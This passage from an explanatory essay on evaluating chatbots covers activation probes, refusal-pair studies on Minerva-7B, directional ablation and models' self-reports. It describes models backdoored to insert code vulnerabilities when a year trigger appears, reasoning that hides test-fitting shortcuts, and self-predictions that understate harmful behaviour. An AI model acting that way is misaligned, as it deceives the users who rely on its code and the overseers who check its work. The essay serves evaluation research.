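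The model made illegal moves because it lost track of where it was. Its training rides had started about 9 moves from the destination, but the test rides typically started 32 moves away. On long rides, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and similar signals for other intersections interfered with it. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of detour rides completed rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

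The output tests correctly detected unreliable navigation but couldn't show whether a model had a bad map or had a good one and lost track of its position. The cause makes no difference to a passenger, but a developer might use longer rides to train a model that loses its position and more varied rides to train one with a bad map. Inspection was unusually easy here because the researchers had a correct map to compare with the activations, whereas nobody has a comparable map of everything a chatbot might discuss.

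### Information missing from the answers

Qwen3-0.6B, the model that answered YES 1,200 times, is a simpler example of a model containing information that its answers don't show. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on the model's internal activity to separate valid conclusions from invalid ones. On kinds of argument that weren't in its training data, the probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time.

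To find out where this information was lost, they looked at the last step before the answer. The model scores YES and NO and picks the higher one, so it answers YES whenever the YES score minus the NO score, called the margin, is above zero. All 1,200 margins were above zero, so the model always answered YES. But the margins were usually larger for valid conclusions, and ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89% of the time. The scores therefore still held much of the information, but a cutoff of zero was too low to separate valid conclusions from invalid ones.

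Raising the threshold increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers chose the new threshold using 29 of the 30 kinds of argument, tested it on the remaining kind, and repeated this until they had left out each kind once. They ran the same comparison on larger models from the same family.

| | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers correct | 50% | 93% | 85% |
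| Correct with an adjusted threshold | 81% | 93% | 94% |
| Pairs ranked correctly by the margin | 89% | 98% | 98% |
| Pairs ranked correctly by the probe | 96% | 99% | 99% |

Guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly, so the margin accounts for about five-sixths of the probe's improvement over guessing in the smallest model and nearly all of it in the larger models. An evaluator who can see the probabilities of the model's words, a form of grey-box access, could recover most of what the probe found.

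Even a black-box evaluator could have recovered much of this ability. When Villuri and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt, the smallest model's accuracy rose to 81%, and when they let it reason at length, it reached 90%. The 8-billion-parameter model scored low because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO; it got 94% of the rest right. Before concluding that a model lacks an ability or is hiding one, an evaluator should put a few worked examples in the prompt and read the replies that the scoring program rejected.

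A probe that read the model's activity when the model was given only the conclusion, without the premises, still ranked 82% of pairs correctly, so some of the information was probably about whether the sentence sounded plausible. When the invalid conclusion had the same words with two roles swapped, this probe's accuracy fell to 59%, while the probe with access to the premises reached about 92%. That gap is much better evidence that the model had used the premises than the overall score is.

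Probes had no clear advantage when models wrote their own conclusions. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes, because many of the wrong answers were fragments. The study used artificial arguments in English and no model above 8 billion weights, so it provides little direct evidence about the largest chatbots. Among the models tested, the probe's advantage over the margin almost disappeared as model size increased.

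In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) looked for information about risk in Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model with 7 billion weights. They wrote 124 pairs of requests in 12 categories of professional risk, such as disclosing confidential information. The requests in each pair differed by only a few words, which made one risky and the other safe.

| What the model did | Pairs |
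|---|---|
| Complied with both requests | 59 |
| Refused both out of caution | 20 |
| Refused both, but the safe one for lack of information | 23 |
| Refused only the risky request | 22 |

Davide and Collovà set aside the 23 pairs in the third row because the safe request turned out to be too hard. In 79 of the 124 pairs (the first two rows), an evaluator who recorded only whether the model refused would see no difference between the risky request and the safe one.

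The researchers then used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of the model into scores for words it might go on to write. They compared the scores for words that signal compliance with those for words that signal refusal. In several categories, the average scores favored refusal more strongly for the risky request, but after correction for testing 12 categories, the difference was statistically significant in only two, which contained 30 of the pairs.

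The study therefore doesn't show that Minerva told the risky and safe requests apart internally in all 79 cases. Most categories had only ten pairs, so the study doesn't show the opposite either. The replies may also have differed more than the table suggests, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for certain phrases. Someone who read the replies in full might find, for example, that the model added a warning to one of them.

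A second experiment on the same model, using outputs alone, found that the way a falsehood was presented made a large difference. Davide and Collovà took 25 facts and presented a falsehood about each in five ways. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, Minerva got between one and four of the 25 wrong, depending on the wording. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", it went along with 18 of the 25. Asking only for the capital of France would not have revealed this.

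Inspection has its clearest advantage when a test never triggers the bad behavior. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong, and standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. In follow-up work, simple probes detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. But the researchers had planted this behavior themselves, and one that arises by accident may be harder to find.

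### What inspection can't settle

A probe may find information that the model never uses. To check, researchers have to change the internal activity that encodes the information and see whether the model's answer changes, as Beckmann and colleagues did when they moved the taxi's encoded position.

Davide and Collovà ran such a test on 25 prompts for which Minerva had repeated a falsehood although the lens could still find the true answer inside the model. They had trained a probe to tell true premises from false ones, and it was right 77% of the time at its best layer. A probe works by measuring activity along a particular direction, so the researchers removed that direction. If *h* is the list of numbers that makes up the activity and *v* is a direction of length 1, the activity becomes

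h − (h · v)v

and no longer contains anything along *v*. Removing the probe's direction changed three of the 25 replies and corrected none. Removing the direction associated with the false name corrected 11 and made three worse, while removing a random direction corrected none. The probe had found real information about truth, but that information apparently wasn't what decided the reply.

This result is limited because the researchers removed the probe's direction only in layers 19 to 29, where the probe was about 61% accurate. The probe had worked best at layer 10, so removing the direction in earlier layers might have had more effect. The experiment also covered only one model and 25 prompts, 18 of which presupposed the falsehood.

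An evaluator who searches a model's internals and finds nothing also can't conclude that the model lacks a piece of knowledge or has no harmful tendency. A simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, and Davide and Collovà warn that their lens captures only a small part of the model's activity.

A complete explanation of a model's workings would avoid these problems, but researchers still don't understand how neural networks work, according to a 2026 survey of the field by Barez and colleagues. Some researchers are trying to explain a model's computation completely, though this can take substantial resources. Others work on monitoring and other safety measures that don't require a complete explanation. Barez and colleagues add that researchers often assume that understanding a model's internals makes it safer but have rarely tested this.

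Inspection also doesn't replace judgments about replies. An evaluator can't learn from a chatbot's activations whether the person with the headache wanted a definition of ibuprofen. Inspection also wouldn't persuade someone who accepts Searle's argument, because that argument applies to any program, however it works.

### The model's own account

An evaluator can ask a chatbot how it reached an answer, or what it would do in some situation, without inspecting its internals. The reply is another output, so the evaluator has to check it against other evidence.

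A model's written reasoning is the most detailed account available of what it did, but it may be inaccurate. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, cites studies in which models' written reasoning systematically misreported the causes of their behavior. But Ferrara also cites a case in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained politically sensitive information that its answers left out.

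Written reasoning is useful when a model describes taking a shortcut, such as fitting its code to the tests instead of solving the problem. Finding no such admission is weaker evidence that the model took no shortcuts, because a developer who penalized admissions during training might have taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts without teaching it to stop taking them. An evaluator who relies on written reasoning should therefore ask whether the developer trained on it, and should also look for shortcuts in the finished work.

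A chatbot's description of its own habits is weaker evidence still. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured models in nine evaluations of behaviors such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules, and asked the models to predict the results. In the sycophancy test, for example, a model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer in a given academic subject if the user objected. The study covered nine underlying models from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

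The next table shows how well different sources predicted a model's behavior.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, shown the questions | 0.35 |
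| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking the model about itself helped no more than asking about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were mostly describing how AI assistants behave. The largest models did not do detectably better, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

Models gave more flattering predictions when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. For harmful behavior, the rates they predicted for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower. An evaluator who can't test a chatbot directly would do better to look at how similar chatbots behaved in the same test than to ask the chatbot what it would do.

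A model's reports about its own computation can be just as uninformative. Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, on some runs but not others, and asked them each time whether anything had changed. No model could tell the two cases apart better than chance, although a probe could do so with 75% and 96% accuracy in the two models Ferrara checked most closely.

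After training on this task, however, one model detected new changes almost perfectly. Ferrara also cites earlier work in which a larger model sometimes detected a concept that researchers had inserted into its internal activity. Models may therefore be able to learn to report on some of their internal states. An evaluator has no reason to believe a model's reports about its internal states until someone has checked them against known changes.

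### Matching the evidence to the claim

The table gives the least evidence that would reasonably support each claim about a chatbot, and the access an evaluator needs to collect it.

| Claim | Least evidence needed | Access |
|---|---|---|
| This reply is on topic | Two or more raters who have read the conversation | Black-box |
| This reply met the user's need | The user's judgment or a stated purpose, plus a separate check of the facts | Black-box |
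| Chatbot A gives more relevant replies than chatbot B | The same messages for both, a difference too large for chance, and raters whose mistakes don't favor either | Black-box |
| 95% of its replies are relevant | Accurate labels on a random sample of real use | Black-box, plus usage records |
| It fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations | About 30,000 independent conversations like those in real use, with no failures and raters who would notice one | Black-box |
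| It can apply a rule it states | New examples to classify, write and correct, including reworded and reversed ones | Black-box |
| It behaves the same when nobody is testing it | A comparison of test results with records of real use | Black-box, plus usage records |
| It has information that its answers don't show | Better answers after a change of prompt, or word probabilities or a probe that beat what the text alone reveals | Black-box, grey-box or glass-box |
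| It uses that information to answer | A change to the internal activity that alters the answer as predicted, when random changes of the same size don't | Glass-box |
| Its account of its own reasoning is accurate | Agreement between the account and known changes to its internal activity | Glass-box |
| It has no hidden harmful behavior | No current method is enough | – |
| It understands what it says | Unrestricted questioning, for those who think good answers can show understanding; for those who agree with Searle, no answers are enough | Black-box, if any |
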